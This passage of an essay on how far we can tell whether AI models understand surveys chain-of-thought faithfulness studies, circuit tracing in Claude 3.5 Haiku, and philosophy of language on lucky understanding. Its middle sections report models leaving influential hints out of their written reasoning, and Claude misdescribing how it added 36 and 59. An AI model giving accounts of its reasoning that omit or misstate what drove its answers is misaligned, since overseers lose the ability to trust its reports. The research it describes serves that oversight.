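Beger and colleagues checked whether each model's stated rule fitted the grid it produced. The two matched in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the model and on whether it received digits or images. They take this as evidence that the rules are reasonable proxies for the models' reasoning, but grant that a model may not have used the rule it states. On the strip 1 4 8, yellow fits both Claude's rule about the second-smallest code and the rule "output the middle colour".

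o3's wrong grids are better evidence than its correct ones that its stated rules guided its answers. It gave 61 wrong grids alongside unintended rules, and since its grids nearly always matched its rules, most of the 61 were probably the grids those rules produce. If o3 had used the intended rule and made up a different one afterwards, it would have got these puzzles right. So the stated rule, or one very like it, probably did guide those answers. Its correct grids don't rule out that it made up the stated rule afterwards.

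Researchers who study faithfulness face the same difficulty. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports Parcalabescu and Frank's view that existing tests can be seen as measuring whether a model's outputs are consistent, not how the model works inside. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes one inconsistency that researchers look for, in which a model defends the same answer to two contradictory questions with different reasoning. For instance, a model might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when asked whether it is shorter, with a plausible argument each time. In that case, something other than the arguments is probably producing the answers.

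### Do models mention the hints they use?

Researchers can learn more by planting a cue themselves, because they then know part of the route. In 2025 a team at Anthropic did this with two reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Young (2026) describes the test in *Lie to Me* and repeats a version of it on newer models.

The Anthropic team added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. One kind attributed an answer to an expert, and another put an answer key in the question's metadata. The team then counted how often the model's written reasoning acknowledged a hint that had influenced its answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left the hint out tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a long and detailed explanation can still omit something that influenced the answer.

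Young tested 12 open-weight models, several from late 2025 or early 2026, on 498 questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds of hint, which all pointed to the same wrong option. Young counted a hint as an influence if the model switched to that option. With the five hints that used words, models switched 10,276 times, or in about a third of runs. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. By this measure, the models acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time overall, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

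DeepSeek-R1 was in both tests, and its rate rose from 39% to 74.8%. Young suggests that more explicit hints, updates to the model and a looser standard for acknowledgement may explain the difference, so the higher rates can't be taken as evidence of progress.

The measured rate depends heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young also tried a method that accepted any reasoning with a telltale phrase, such as "the professor believes", and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three models. The table compares the acknowledgement rates under the two methods.

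| What the hint claimed | Telltale phrases, then panel | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer before | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The metadata gives this as the answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access revealed this answer | 88.4% | 79.4% |

Models nearly always mentioned the professor, but Claude judged that the models' reasoning relied on the professor's opinion only about half the time. A model can note that the professor favours option C, discuss the question at length, and then present C as its own conclusion. A reader would learn that the model saw the hint, but not that the hint changed its answer.

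Some switches may have had nothing to do with the hint, because each model answered each question only once without a hint, and small changes in wording can alter an answer. Such switches were probably rare, since the sixth kind of hint, which only moved the wrong option to first place, produced just 186 switches. But the hint about the model's own earlier choice produced only 650. If 186 of those were accidental, the true acknowledgement rate for that hint would be about 50% instead of 35.5%.

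Users often read only the final answer. A rough keyword count found some mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning and none of its answers. Young calls this suppression, but a model may just keep its answers short and leave out most of its working, including the hint.

Young's hints all led to wrong answers. In an experiment by Cornish and Rogers that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time, but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If other models behave the same way, they are least likely to mention an unintended cue when it has helped them.

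Written reasoning can still be useful evidence. If a model writes that it picked C because the answer key says so, there is little reason to doubt it. But reasoning that doesn't mention a cue is only weak evidence that the model didn't use it.

A model's written reasoning can also be part of its route to an answer, since the model reads what it has already written as it continues. Lanham and colleagues, whose work Young summarises, tested this by cutting Claude models' reasoning short or inserting mistakes into it and checking whether the answer changed. The effect varied substantially from task to task. Where the answer stayed the same, it apparently depended little on the written steps.

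### Finding a feature and changing it

Researchers can run the same kind of experiment inside the network. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did so in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. In one example, the model correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They investigated whether it works out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalls the capital of Texas, or has memorised a similar sentence.

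1. Single neurons are hard to interpret because each plays a part in many unrelated tasks. The researchers therefore trained a second network to imitate Claude's neurons using 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time.
2. They looked at the passages of text that activate each feature and gave it a label. For example, they labelled one group of features "Texas".
3. They traced which features strengthened which others as the network completed the sentence. They dropped those with little effect and grouped the rest into a diagram. It ran from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from "Texas" and "capital" to "say Austin".
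4. The diagram describes the imitation, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, they suppressed one group of features at a time in Claude itself and checked whether the other features and the answer changed as predicted.
5. They replaced one group with another to see whether they could steer the model to a particular new answer.

When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, it completed the sentence with words that weren't capitals. The model answered "Sacramento" after they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, which they had found using a sentence about Oakland.

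The replacement is the most convincing part, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not produce Sacramento. But Lindsey and colleagues found signs of a shortcut operating alongside the two-step reasoning, so a model may take more than one route even for a single sentence.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, it uses two pathways at the same time, rather than working from right to left and carrying digits. One pathway estimates the size of the answer. A feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activates another for sums near 92. The other pathway works out the last digit exactly. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates another for sums ending in 5.

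Together they give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. The estimate can be rough, since anything less than 5 away from the true sum gives the right answer.

Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had got 95. It answered that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. But when they traced how it had produced 95 in that conversation, they found the same features as before. They think the mismatch arises because the model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, whereas the pathways it uses to add develop because they help it predict the right numbers.

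### Does the false explanation count against its understanding?

It doesn't count against the model's ability to use addition across cases, including many that aren't presented as sums. The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 is also active when the model predicts the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 came out in 1960, so volume 36 is from 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers swapped this feature for one that adds 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

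The false explanation also doesn't show that the model fails to grasp why 95 is right. "How did you get that?" can be a request for a justification or for a report of what happened. Claude's answer is a false report but a good justification, because it describes a valid method and applies it correctly. Asking Claude how the answer would change if the digits were different could test whether it grasps the justification or has merely learned to recite it.

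People don't fully know their own methods either. Anthropic points out that even neuroscientists don't know all the details of how their brains work. An adult might work out 36 + 59 by adding 60 to 36 and taking away 1, but describe carrying when a child asks how to do it. We wouldn't conclude that this adult doesn't understand addition.

The comparison is imperfect, though, because the adult could probably give the true account if pressed, and nothing in the experiment suggests that Claude could. Not knowing how one's neurons add 6 and 9 is also different from reporting steps one never took.

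The mismatch is a good reason not to rely on Claude's explanation to predict its mistakes. Someone who believed the explanation might expect Claude to forget to carry and answer 85, but a poor estimate could also lead to 85. With 32 + 51, there is nothing to carry, so forgetting to carry can't cause a mistake, but a model with a poor estimate might still be out by ten and answer 73 or 93.

### The case for looking inside

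Some philosophers think we need evidence about a model's inner workings before we credit it with any understanding. Grzankowski (2024) argues this in *Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the Importance of Inner Interpretability*, against a 2023 Microsoft study. The researchers gave GPT-4 a wide range of tasks, some inspired by psychology, and concluded that it showed "sparks" of general intelligence.

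Grzankowski objects that a psychological test relies on background knowledge about whoever takes it. When a child passes a test, we can infer that the child is thinking much as an adult would, partly because we know that children's brains are like adults'. We have no comparable knowledge about a language model, which has also read far more text than any child. So a test that works for children may not work for models, which might only be imitating intelligent behaviour.

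Grzankowski illustrates the alternative with research by Wang and colleagues on GPT-2 Small, a very small model from 2019. Given a sentence such as "Mary and John went shopping, and John handed some milk to", the model continues with "Mary". Wang and colleagues found a circuit that identifies the names in the sentence, removes any that occur twice, and outputs the one that is left, rather than using knowledge that people don't usually give things to themselves. Grzankowski says he doesn't object to the process because it differs from the human method, but he thinks it looks more like mechanical pattern matching than competence with the verb "give".

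A firmer reason to discount the rule is that it is narrow. Given "John went shopping with Mary, and John dropped his wallet. A stranger picked it up and gave it back to", a model should answer "John", but one that relied only on this rule would remove John and say "Mary". This is an ordinary discriminating test that anyone could run without examining the model's internals. But a tester who had seen only the model's correct answers might never think of it, and knowing about the circuit would let them write dozens of such sentences.

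Grzankowski also gives an example in which the route matters even when the outputs are the same. Two models reject every mortgage application from Hispanic Americans. One relies on an odd, financially irrelevant property that happens to coincide perfectly with being Hispanic, while the other represents applicants' ethnicity and uses it. He thinks the bank should shut down both, but that only the second is implementing racism.

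Grzankowski holds that a system shows a spark of intelligence when it uses its internal states because of what they represent. His best example is the Othello network, whose moves changed when researchers altered its internal record of the board. He claims only that the network is doing more than looking up moves, not that it is an intelligent player.

### The case for starting with behaviour

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that researchers can't tell what an internal state is without studying how the system behaves in many different situations. Much of their argument concerns probes, which are small separate networks that learn to predict some property from a model's internal activity. For example, researchers might give a probe a model's activity on thousands of sentences, along with labels marking which sentences are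 true. Even if the probe then sorts new sentences correctly, their argument implies that this alone doesn't show that the model represents truth.

But a probe for "true" might instead be detecting "experts believe this", because experts widely believe most of the true sentences in such a collection. Friedman and Duede mention an early probe that was trained on affirmative sentences and failed when other researchers tested it on negated ones. The quus problem arises again for internal states, because other labels for the state will fit the same cases.

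Their main example is the difference between believing something and accepting it for a practical purpose. A lawyer may accept that her client is innocent while she prepares the defence, without believing it. In both states she will reason from his innocence and act on it. We could find out which state she is in by seeing whether her attitude shifts when the practical stakes change, since acceptance depends on the stakes and belief is supposed to depend on the evidence. A probe that has only sorted sentences into true and false can't distinguish belief from acceptance.

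Friedman and Duede borrow an analogy from the neuroscientist John Krakauer and his colleagues, who doubted that anyone could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather in isolation. A biologist who already knows that birds fly by flapping their wings can investigate what feathers contribute. Similarly, Friedman and Duede want researchers to vary a model's prompts, tools, training and conversation history before looking for the mechanisms behind what they observe.

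These objections are strongest against probes, which show only that some internal activity correlates with some property. Lindsey and colleagues changed the activity and predicted the result, but they still relied on behaviour. They began with a sentence the model completed correctly, and they say that effects on the model's actual output are the most important check on their diagrams. The swap from Texas to California is convincing because the model then output "Sacramento".

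The two sides are therefore closer than they sound. Grzankowski is right that a list of correct answers doesn't reveal the route, and Friedman and Duede are right that we can't interpret an internal state without knowing how it affects behaviour. Their disagreement is more about where to start. There is a good case for looking inside a model early when checking for unintended routes, because this can reveal a rival rule that no tester has thought of. But testers still need new cases to find out how far that rule extends.

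### How much of a route can researchers see?

Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and say that even those capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The imitation network doesn't reproduce Claude's activity exactly, and it doesn't explain the part of the network that moves information between words. The examples show that Claude 3.5 Haiku can work in these ways, but not how often it does, let alone how models much larger than it work.

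Researchers also have to choose how to describe what they find, as they did when they read the Othello board in terms of "my" and "your" discs. How much detail an explanation gives affects whether it counts as faithful. Claude's explanation of 36 + 59 was partly true, since the model did use a memorised result for 6 and 9, but the part about carrying was false. If Claude had said only "I added the two numbers", nobody would have called the explanation unfaithful.

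A more detailed explanation isn't always a better one. Grzankowski imagines seeing a colleague wave a book around the office. A neuroscientist could explain this by describing the colleague's brain chemistry, and a philosopher by saying that the colleague wants to swat a fly. Both explanations might be true, but only the second gives us reason to expect the waving to stop when the fly leaves. He concludes that a description of a model at the lowest level can't show whether it is using representations. Friedman and Duede likewise think that studying only a model's components is the wrong way to answer most of the questions people ask about models.

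A sensible way to choose a level is to ask which possible routes we are trying to tell apart. For the middle-colour puzzle, a researcher could look for features that respond to the size of a colour code, suppress them, and see whether Claude's answer to the strip 4 1 8 changes from yellow to blue. It would not matter for this question which neurons carry those features.

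## Has a listener understood who gets the speaker's meaning right by luck?

Even if researchers could trace exactly how an assistant worked out which person its user was talking about, they would still have to decide whether working it out that way counts as understanding the user. Philosophers of language have argued over a similar question since 1976, when Brian Loar described a listener who identifies the right man by luck.

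### The man on television

Smith and Jones see the same man on the train every morning, and they have just been talking about him. The television in front of them is showing an interview with this man, but neither realises it is him. Smith says "He is a stockbroker", meaning the man on television. Jones thinks Smith means the man on the train. Jones therefore ends up believing that the right man is a stockbroker, but Loar judges that Jones "has failed to understand Smith's utterance".

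Onofri (2019), in *Loar's Puzzle, Similarity, and Knowledge of Reference*, supports this judgement by imagining how the conversation might continue. Jones asks whether Smith can tell the man's job from what he reads on the train. Smith says he was talking about the man on television and has no idea what the man on the train does. Jones apologises, and both think there has been a misunderstanding.

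Ray Buchanan gave a similar example in 2014. Smith is sitting on a park bench with a newspaper story about Bob Dylan's business ventures. He gestures at the story's photograph and says "That rock star is a stockbroker". Jones thinks he means a man opposite them, who happens to be Dylan. Jones knows what the words mean and thinks of the right person, but again he seems not to have understood.

The two examples count against the simple view that a listener understands a statement if they come to attribute the same property to the same thing as the speaker. Jones does this in both examples, so if he has still misunderstood, understanding takes more than arriving at the right content.

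### The right Sam for the wrong reason

An AI assistant can also carry out an instruction correctly by luck. A user has been telling her assistant about her editor, Sam Ortiz, and says "Email the draft to Sam". Her address book also lists her accountant, Sam Patel. The assistant picks the first Sam alphabetically, which is Ortiz, and the draft reaches the right person.

Nobody in the debate over Loar's example discusses a case like this. Onofri considers only simple statements, and Valente, in *On Successful Communication, Intentions and False Beliefs*, considers only assertions between people. Extending their arguments to instructions given to models is an inference, and the cases differ in two ways. First, someone who gives an instruction usually wants to get something done, so she may care less than Smith about how the listener identified the person she meant. Second, Smith and Jones have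 mistaken one man for two, but nobody has made that mistake about Sam Ortiz.

In each example, the listener picks the right person by a route that would have led to the wrong person if the facts had been slightly different.

### A matching way of thinking

Loar's explanation draws on the philosopher Gottlob Frege, who pointed out that people can think of one thing in different ways without realising that it is one thing. Ancient Babylonians, for example, thought the Venus they saw in the evening and the Venus they saw in the morning were two different objects. Loar concluded that Smith was communicating a way of thinking about the man as well as a fact about him. Jones missed this because he thought of the man as a fellow passenger. Later philosophers required only that the listener's way of thinking be similar enough to the speaker's, not identical.

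Onofri argues that even the relaxed version is too strict. A hotel security guard sees on camera that someone is following a new guest, finds the guest's number and texts him "You are in danger". The guest had glanced at the same screen earlier, but the picture was blurred and he thought he was looking at somebody else. He reads the text, thinks "I am in danger" and leaves. He has clearly understood the text, although the guard thinks of him as the man in the video and the guest believes he isn't that man.

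A defender of Loar could reply that both of them think of the guest as the person the text addresses. Onofri answers with another example. Rudolf Lingens writes novels under the name Leo Peter. Gustav Lauben, who doesn't know this, asks him to pass on a note to Peter. While Lauben is writing it, amnesia makes Lingens forget both his pen name and the request. The note says "You are a great writer", and Lingens takes it as praise for himself. It is about him, but he has misunderstood it. Lingens also thinks of himself as the person the note addresses, so if that much similarity is enough for the hotel guest to count as understanding, it should be enough for Lingens too.

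Ordinary conversation raises the same difficulty. If Paula tells Charlotte "You are tall", Paula thinks of Charlotte as the person she is talking to, while Charlotte thinks of herself as "I", yet Charlotte understands perfectly well. A University of Oslo (2024) seminar abstract describes how Loar's example, which philosophers had long taken as support for Frege's approach, may now be a problem for it.

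Loar's requirement implies, plausibly, that the alphabetical assistant has not understood the user, because she thinks of Sam as her editor and the assistant picks him out as the first Sam in a list. But suppose the assistant had instead looked in her calendar and found a meeting with Sam Ortiz that afternoon to discuss the draft. It would then have picked him out as the person she was meeting. She may not have been thinking of him that way, but it would be harsh to say that the assistant had misunderstood her. To avoid that result, a defender of the requirement would need a standard of similarity that accepts the calendar and rejects the list.

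### The way the speaker intended

Buchanan thought Loar had overlooked a simpler explanation. Loar assumed that understanding a remark just means recognising what the speaker asserted. But Paul Grice had already argued that speakers expect listeners to use some particular feature of what they say or do to work out what they mean. A listener can miss that feature and still arrive at the right content.

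In Buchanan's example, Smith is not allowed to speak or write for a day because of a religious holiday. He draws a mountain to tell Jones that he would like to see a cowboy film called *Flat-top Mountain*. Jones thinks the drawing is of a cowboy hat and infers that Smith wants to see *Flat-top Mountain*. He gets the right film without seeing what Smith wanted him to see in the drawing. Similarly, in the television example, Smith expected Jones to use the fact that there was a man on the television in front of them, and Jones didn't.

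Buchanan also thought Loar's approach could not explain his drawing example. Valente disagrees, because a follower of Frege can say that Jones associated the drawing with the wrong way of thinking, as a hat rather than a mountain. Valente still prefers Buchanan's account because it relies on something everyone already accepts, that listeners have to recognise speakers' intentions, and needs no further assumptions about what is in the content of a remark.

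Onofri objects that Buchanan can't separate the hotel guest from the novelist either. If the guard wanted the guest to rely on how he looked in the video, the guest didn't. If the guard only wanted him to notice whom the text addressed, Lingens noticed the same thing about his note. But Buchanan seems to have a good answer. Lauben expected Lingens to remember that the note was for Peter, and Lingens had forgotten. The guard expected the guest to rely on the fact that the text came to his own phone, and the guest did.

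*Referential Intentions* (Unnsteinsson 2018) retells a more awkward example from Andrew Peet. This time Jones realises that Smith expects him to use the man on television to work out whom Smith means. But he thinks Smith is drawing attention to how much that man looks like the one on the train, and concludes that Smith is talking about the man on the train. Jones has used the feature Smith intended and reached the right man, but he has still misunderstood Smith.

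Unnsteinsson replies that Buchanan only said what understanding requires, not what is enough for it. This is correct, but it leaves Buchanan's account incomplete. Buchanan could add that Smith intended every step of the inference and not just its starting point. But speakers rarely have such a detailed route in mind. Peet (2022), in *Collective Communicative Intentions in Context*, notes that they are often somewhat indifferent even to exactly which message their audience recovers. Valente points out that if understanding required listeners to follow a precise route, it might hardly ever happen.

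The user with two Sams presumably expected her assistant to use the fact that she had just been talking about Ortiz. On a strict reading of her intention, an assistant that relied on her calendar took an unintended route. But she probably never chose between the conversation and the calendar, and would have been happy for the assistant to use any good evidence about which Sam she meant. On this broader reading, relying on the calendar fits her intention, but going by alphabetical order doesn't. The broader reading seems better, because people who give instructions usually let the listener decide how to work out what they mean.

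### Would the speaker mind?

Unnsteinsson asks how Smith would react if he found out that Jones had misunderstood him. Suppose that after the drawing, Jones takes off his bowler hat and asks Smith to draw that one too. Smith might explain that he had drawn a mountain, or he might not bother, since they are going to the right film anyway. Unnsteinsson calls cases like this permissive. In Loar's example, Smith can't reasonably ignore the mistake, because as far as he knows there are two men and Jones has picked the wrong one.

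Unnsteinsson argues that the difference is Smith's false belief that there are two men. If Smith knew they were the same man, Loar's example would be permissive too. Unnsteinsson suggests that referring to something works properly only when the speaker isn't confused about its identity in this way. Loar's example would then resemble an optical illusion, in which a normally reliable mechanism goes wrong, and would be a poor basis for a general theory of communication.

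Onofri and Valente both reply by changing the story slightly, so that Jones sees that Smith is pointing at the television. Smith is just as confused as before, but Jones understands him without difficulty, so the confusion itself doesn't prevent communication. Onofri adds that Unnsteinsson's view would allow a listener's mistake to determine whether the speaker had referred to anyone, which is hard to believe.

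Valente still has to explain why the misunderstanding matters less once Smith and Jones both know that the man on television is the man on the train. He imagines that they have spent hours talking about the man in both roles. Smith then points at the television and says, "He is a stockbroker." Jones misses the gesture and thinks Smith is remembering the man from the train. It is hard to deny that Jones has understood. According to Valente, when people discover that two descriptions fit one person, they combine what they know about him, and their intentions broaden to match. Smith therefore no longer needs Jones to think of the man in one particular way.

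Even then, the right content isn't always enough. Suppose Smith says "That man is that man", pointing at the television for the first phrase and meaning the man on the train by the second. Jones already knows that they are the same man. If he thinks both phrases mean the man on television, he is right about who each one refers to but has missed Smith's point.

The user with the two Sams would give a mixed answer to Unnsteinsson's question. She might not mind that her draft reached Ortiz because O comes before P, but she would probably tell the assistant never to choose a recipient that way again. She can be satisfied with this email and still worry about the next one, so her satisfaction is not good evidence that the assistant understood her.

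### Getting it right without relying on a mistake

Onofri proposes that listeners understand only if they know they have identified what the speaker is talking about. The proposal rests on a comparison with Gettier cases, a type of example named after the philosopher Edmund Gettier. In one such case, someone glances at a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago and forms a true belief about the time, with good reason. Most philosophers would deny that this person knows the time, because the belief is true only by luck. Jones is in a similar position, since he is right about whom Smith means and has good evidence, having just been talking about the man on the train.

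All communication depends on luck to some extent, if only because a speaker might have pointed in the wrong direction by accident. Onofri therefore says that luck rules out understanding when the listener picks the right person only because of a false belief about who is who. Jones fails this condition. If there had been two men, as he believed, he would have picked the wrong one, so one of his mistakes cancelled out another. The hotel guest passes, according to Onofri, because the text would have been addressed to him even if he had not been the man in the video.

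That verdict on the guest depends on what counts as getting the message right. If he hadn't been the man in the video, the word "you" would still have referred to him, but the guard would have been trying to warn someone else. Onofri acknowledges this and relies on what the word refers to. If understanding means recovering what the speaker meant, the guest's success looks more like Jones's than Onofri allows.

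The condition also doesn't apply to the alphabetical assistant, which has no false belief about who is who. Onofri offers the condition as only one of several requirements, and derives it from safety, the more general idea that a belief amounts to knowledge only if it couldn't easily have been false. The assistant's choice is unsafe, because if the user had added a Sam Ellis to her address book last week, he would have received the draft.

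Her calendar is more reliable. It shows a meeting with Ortiz about the draft because he is editing it, which is also why she wants to send it to him. If she had been working on the draft with somebody else, the calendar would probably have shown that.

A learned habit is harder to assess. Suppose the user said "Sam" in 1,000 earlier requests, meaning Ortiz 980 times and Patel 20 times, and the assistant has learned always to choose Ortiz. It is right 98% of the time, so its success with the draft is no great coincidence, but it is wrong every time she means Patel. Whether its choice was safe depends on whether she could easily have meant Patel on this occasion. Perhaps she couldn't have after ten minutes of conversation about her editor, but Onofri admits that any account based on safety has to say which possibilities are close enough to count.

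People rely on such habits too. A colleague who has learned that "Sam" nearly always means Ortiz will usually understand the user, provided he would reconsider if she had just been complaining about her tax return. A tester could check whether the assistant also reconsiders by mentioning Patel before giving the instruction.

### The case for tolerating luck

In 2002 Dean Pettit argued that understanding language doesn't require knowledge. Green (2009) describes Pettit's main example in *Language Understanding and Knowledge of Meaning*. A traveller in Germany doesn't know the word "Krankenschwester" and asks an elderly man on a bench, who says "It means nurse". The answer is right, but the man is senile, speaks no English and gives the same answer to every tourist. The traveller's belief is true by luck, so it isn't knowledge. Yet the traveller can now use the word correctly and will interpret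 it correctly when other people use it. Pettit concludes that the traveller understands the word.

He also imagines a bolt of lightning that alters an English speaker's brain so that German suddenly becomes intelligible. His doctoral thesis, *Understanding language* (Pettit, 2003), argues that understanding is typically a perceptual capacity, at least in native speakers. On this view, we hear speech as already having a meaning, and we understand it if we hear it as having the right one. He thinks this doesn't require beliefs about what the words mean.

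Pettit's argument fits how we treat one another. Few people could say where they learned most of their words, and we still say that someone understands a word after we find out that they learned it from an unreliable source.

Green replies that someone can be disposed to use a thing correctly without yet understanding it. He imagines winning a gadget that nobody can explain to him and correctly guessing that it attaches to the power meter on his bicycle. Before he tries it, he is already disposed to use it properly but doesn't understand what it is for. He comes to understand after a few rides, when he sees that it works. In the same way, Green thinks, the traveller will understand "Krankenschwester" after a few conversations in which nobody looks puzzled. The lightning victim gets this confirmation at once, because the people in the crowd turn out to be saying sensible things.

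This objection is reasonable but makes little practical difference, since Green and Pettit disagree only about the short time before the word is put to use. Brian Weatherson and Adam Sennett think the traveller does know what the word means, in which case the example doesn't show understanding without knowledge. Green rejects their view.

Longworth discusses an argument that understanding must be a kind of knowledge. We learn a great deal from what people tell us, and it is hard to see how we could gain knowledge this way if we were right only by luck about what they had said. Some philosophers go further and hold that passing on knowledge is the purpose of communication. Valente reports that Peter Pagin dismissed this claim as "a piece of metaphysical speculation", and that philosophers still disagree about whether successful communication can be lucky.

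Even if Pettit is right about the traveller, it doesn't follow that Jones understood Smith. Peet, in *Understanding, Luck, and Communicative Value*, distinguishes understanding a sentence from understanding what someone says with it. Pettit's traveller learned the meaning of a word by luck, but will get the word right whenever it comes up from then on. Jones was lucky with one remark and is badly placed to follow the next. If Smith added "I've never seen him before", Jones would be baffled.

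The same distinction applies to an assistant. Suppose an accident of training that nobody can explain left an assistant able to tell which Sam its user meant in any conversation. Pettit's argument gives us a good reason to say that it understands her, because luck was involved only in how it acquired the ability. The argument doesn't support saying the same of an assistant that picks the first Sam in the address book, because that assistant needs luck with every request.

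### Luck that comes after understanding

Sometimes a listener understands perfectly well and then succeeds by luck. In an example from Barceló Aspeitia's *Linguistic Luck beyond Loar Cases*, the outlaws Bonnie and Clyde have tied up several policemen in their hideout. Bonnie hears a rope snap in the living room and shouts that one of them has freed himself. Clyde, at the back of the house, turns to the policeman near him, who by coincidence is also getting loose, and stops him just in time.

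Clyde was thinking of a different policeman from Bonnie, but he correctly understood what she said, which was only that one of the policemen had got free. Barceló Aspeitia argues that luck of this kind depends on what the people involved can take credit for. Bonnie can take credit for warning Clyde, but neither of them can take credit for the warning reaching him just as his own prisoner was escaping.

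An assistant could be lucky in this way too. It might work out from the conversation that the user means Sam Ortiz, then send the draft to an address he no longer uses, which happens to forward his mail. The draft would reach him by luck, even though the assistant had understood whom the user meant. A tester who finds that an instruction succeeded by luck therefore needs to find out whether the assistant was lucky in choosing the person or in choosing the address.

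## How is intended meaning recovered, and do models recover it that way?

A listener often needs more than a speaker's words to work out reliably what the speaker meant. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and Barb says she has to work. She hasn't said that she isn't going, but Alan will take her to mean it. If he had asked what she was doing today, the same reply could have meant just that she was going to work.

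What Barb conveys about the party is an implicature, something a speaker gets across without literally saying it. Three influential accounts try to explain how listeners recover implicatures. Such an account might describe how Alan actually reaches his conclusion, or it might only supply an argument that would justify it. An assistant that reaches the right interpretation by an unusual route may not fit a description of the human process, but the justification could still be available to it.

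### Grice and the argument a listener could give

In the philosopher Paul Grice's analysis of speaker meaning, a speaker means something, roughly, if she intends her audience to believe it, partly because they recognise that intention. Suppose Barb secretly leaves her work rota where Alan will find it. She intends him to conclude that she is busy, but she doesn't mean this in Grice's sense, because she doesn't want him to recognise her intention.

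In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), Grice explained how a listener can recover intentions that the words don't spell out. He thought people in conversation usually follow a cooperative principle, making whatever contribution the conversation calls for at that point. A course handout, *Grice's System*, lists the principle's more specific maxims. Speakers should give as much information as the conversation requires and no more, avoid saying what they believe to be false or have too little evidence for, be relevant, and be clear, brief and orderly.

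Alan could use these assumptions to work out what Barb means:

1. Barb has said that she has to work.
2. There is no reason to think she has stopped cooperating.
3. Her reply would be irrelevant to the question unless she thinks work will keep her from the party.
4. She knows that Alan can see this, and she has done nothing to stop him from drawing the conclusion.
5. So she means that she isn't going.

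Grice required that a listener be able to work out a conversational implicature, but he accepted that people may grasp it intuitively, as long as an argument could replace the intuition. The steps therefore reconstruct how Alan could reason, and Grice didn't claim that Alan goes through them. If Alan concludes from habit that Barb isn't coming, that is consistent with Grice's account.

It is less clear who has to be able to give Grice's argument. If it is enough that somebody could, even Block's machine with its stored conversations would qualify. If Alan has to be able to give it himself, we can ask him to. But when Claude explained how it had added 36 and 59, it justified the answer correctly while misdescribing how it got there, so a model that can produce Grice's argument may not have used it.

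Kasmirli, in *Conversational implicature*, also considers reading Grice's framework as a set of norms for what speakers and listeners ought to do. On that reading, the listener's actual route matters even less. She thinks the approach has attractions but also a serious flaw, because it can't establish norms of implicature that are independent of the speaker. If she is right, we can't determine what Barb implied without considering Barb's intentions as well as the norms.

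### Relevance theory and the first good interpretation

Wilson and Sperber (2004), in *Relevance Theory*, want to describe how listeners mentally process utterances. They agree with Grice that utterances raise expectations of relevance, but question whether a cooperative principle and maxims are also needed. Their central claim is that these expectations are precise and predictable enough to guide a listener to the speaker's meaning.

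In their theory, an utterance is more relevant the more it affects what the listener thinks and the less effort it takes to process. The listener considers interpretations in the order they come to mind and stops at the first one that is relevant enough. Alan might briefly think Barb is telling him that she has a job, but he already knows that. The thought that work will keep her from the party comes to mind easily and answers his question, so he stops there. He doesn't have to notice that her reply seemed irrelevant and then reinterpret it.

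This procedure is a shortcut that works because speakers normally try to make what they say worth the listener's attention. It would fail with a speaker who didn't. Yet Wilson and Sperber think people ordinarily understand one another this way. If they are right, relying on a shortcut doesn't by itself show that a listener has failed to understand.

Sperber and Wilson don't think just any shortcut would do, however. Their paper *Pragmatics, Modularity and Mind-reading* defends the view that interpretation is "metapsychological through and through", meaning that it deals with the speaker's mental states from start to finish. A model that went straight from a sentence to its most common meaning, without any information about who was speaking or why, would not be interpreting in this sense. But their theory is about people, so to conclude that such a model doesn't understand, we would also have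 to assume that understanding must work the same way in machines as in people. That assumption needs defending against the charge of mechanistic chauvinism.

### Rational Speech Acts and what else the speaker could have said

The third account, the Rational Speech Acts model, makes numerical predictions. Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced it in 2012, but the basic idea is much older. *Saying, meaning, and implicating* quotes an example that John Stuart Mill gave in 1867. If someone tells you "I saw some of your children today", you may infer that they didn't see all of them, because they would probably have said so if they had.

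The model has three parts. A literal listener considers only what the words are true of. A speaker chooses words by how well they would convey the intended meaning to the literal listener. A pragmatic listener, who represents a real listener, then infers the meaning that would best explain the speaker's choice.

Suppose the speaker wants to pick out one of three objects, a blue square, a blue circle or a green square, and can use one of the words "blue", "green", "square" and "circle". The literal listener chooses at random among the objects that the word fits. If the speaker means the green square, "green" always succeeds and "square" succeeds half the time. The speaker chooses each word with a probability proportional to its chance of success.

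| Object the speaker has in mind | Words that fit, with their chance of success | How often the speaker says "square" |
|---|---|---|
| Blue square | "blue" 1/2, "square" 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Green square | "green" 1, "square" 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Blue circle | "circle" 1, "blue" 1/2 | never |

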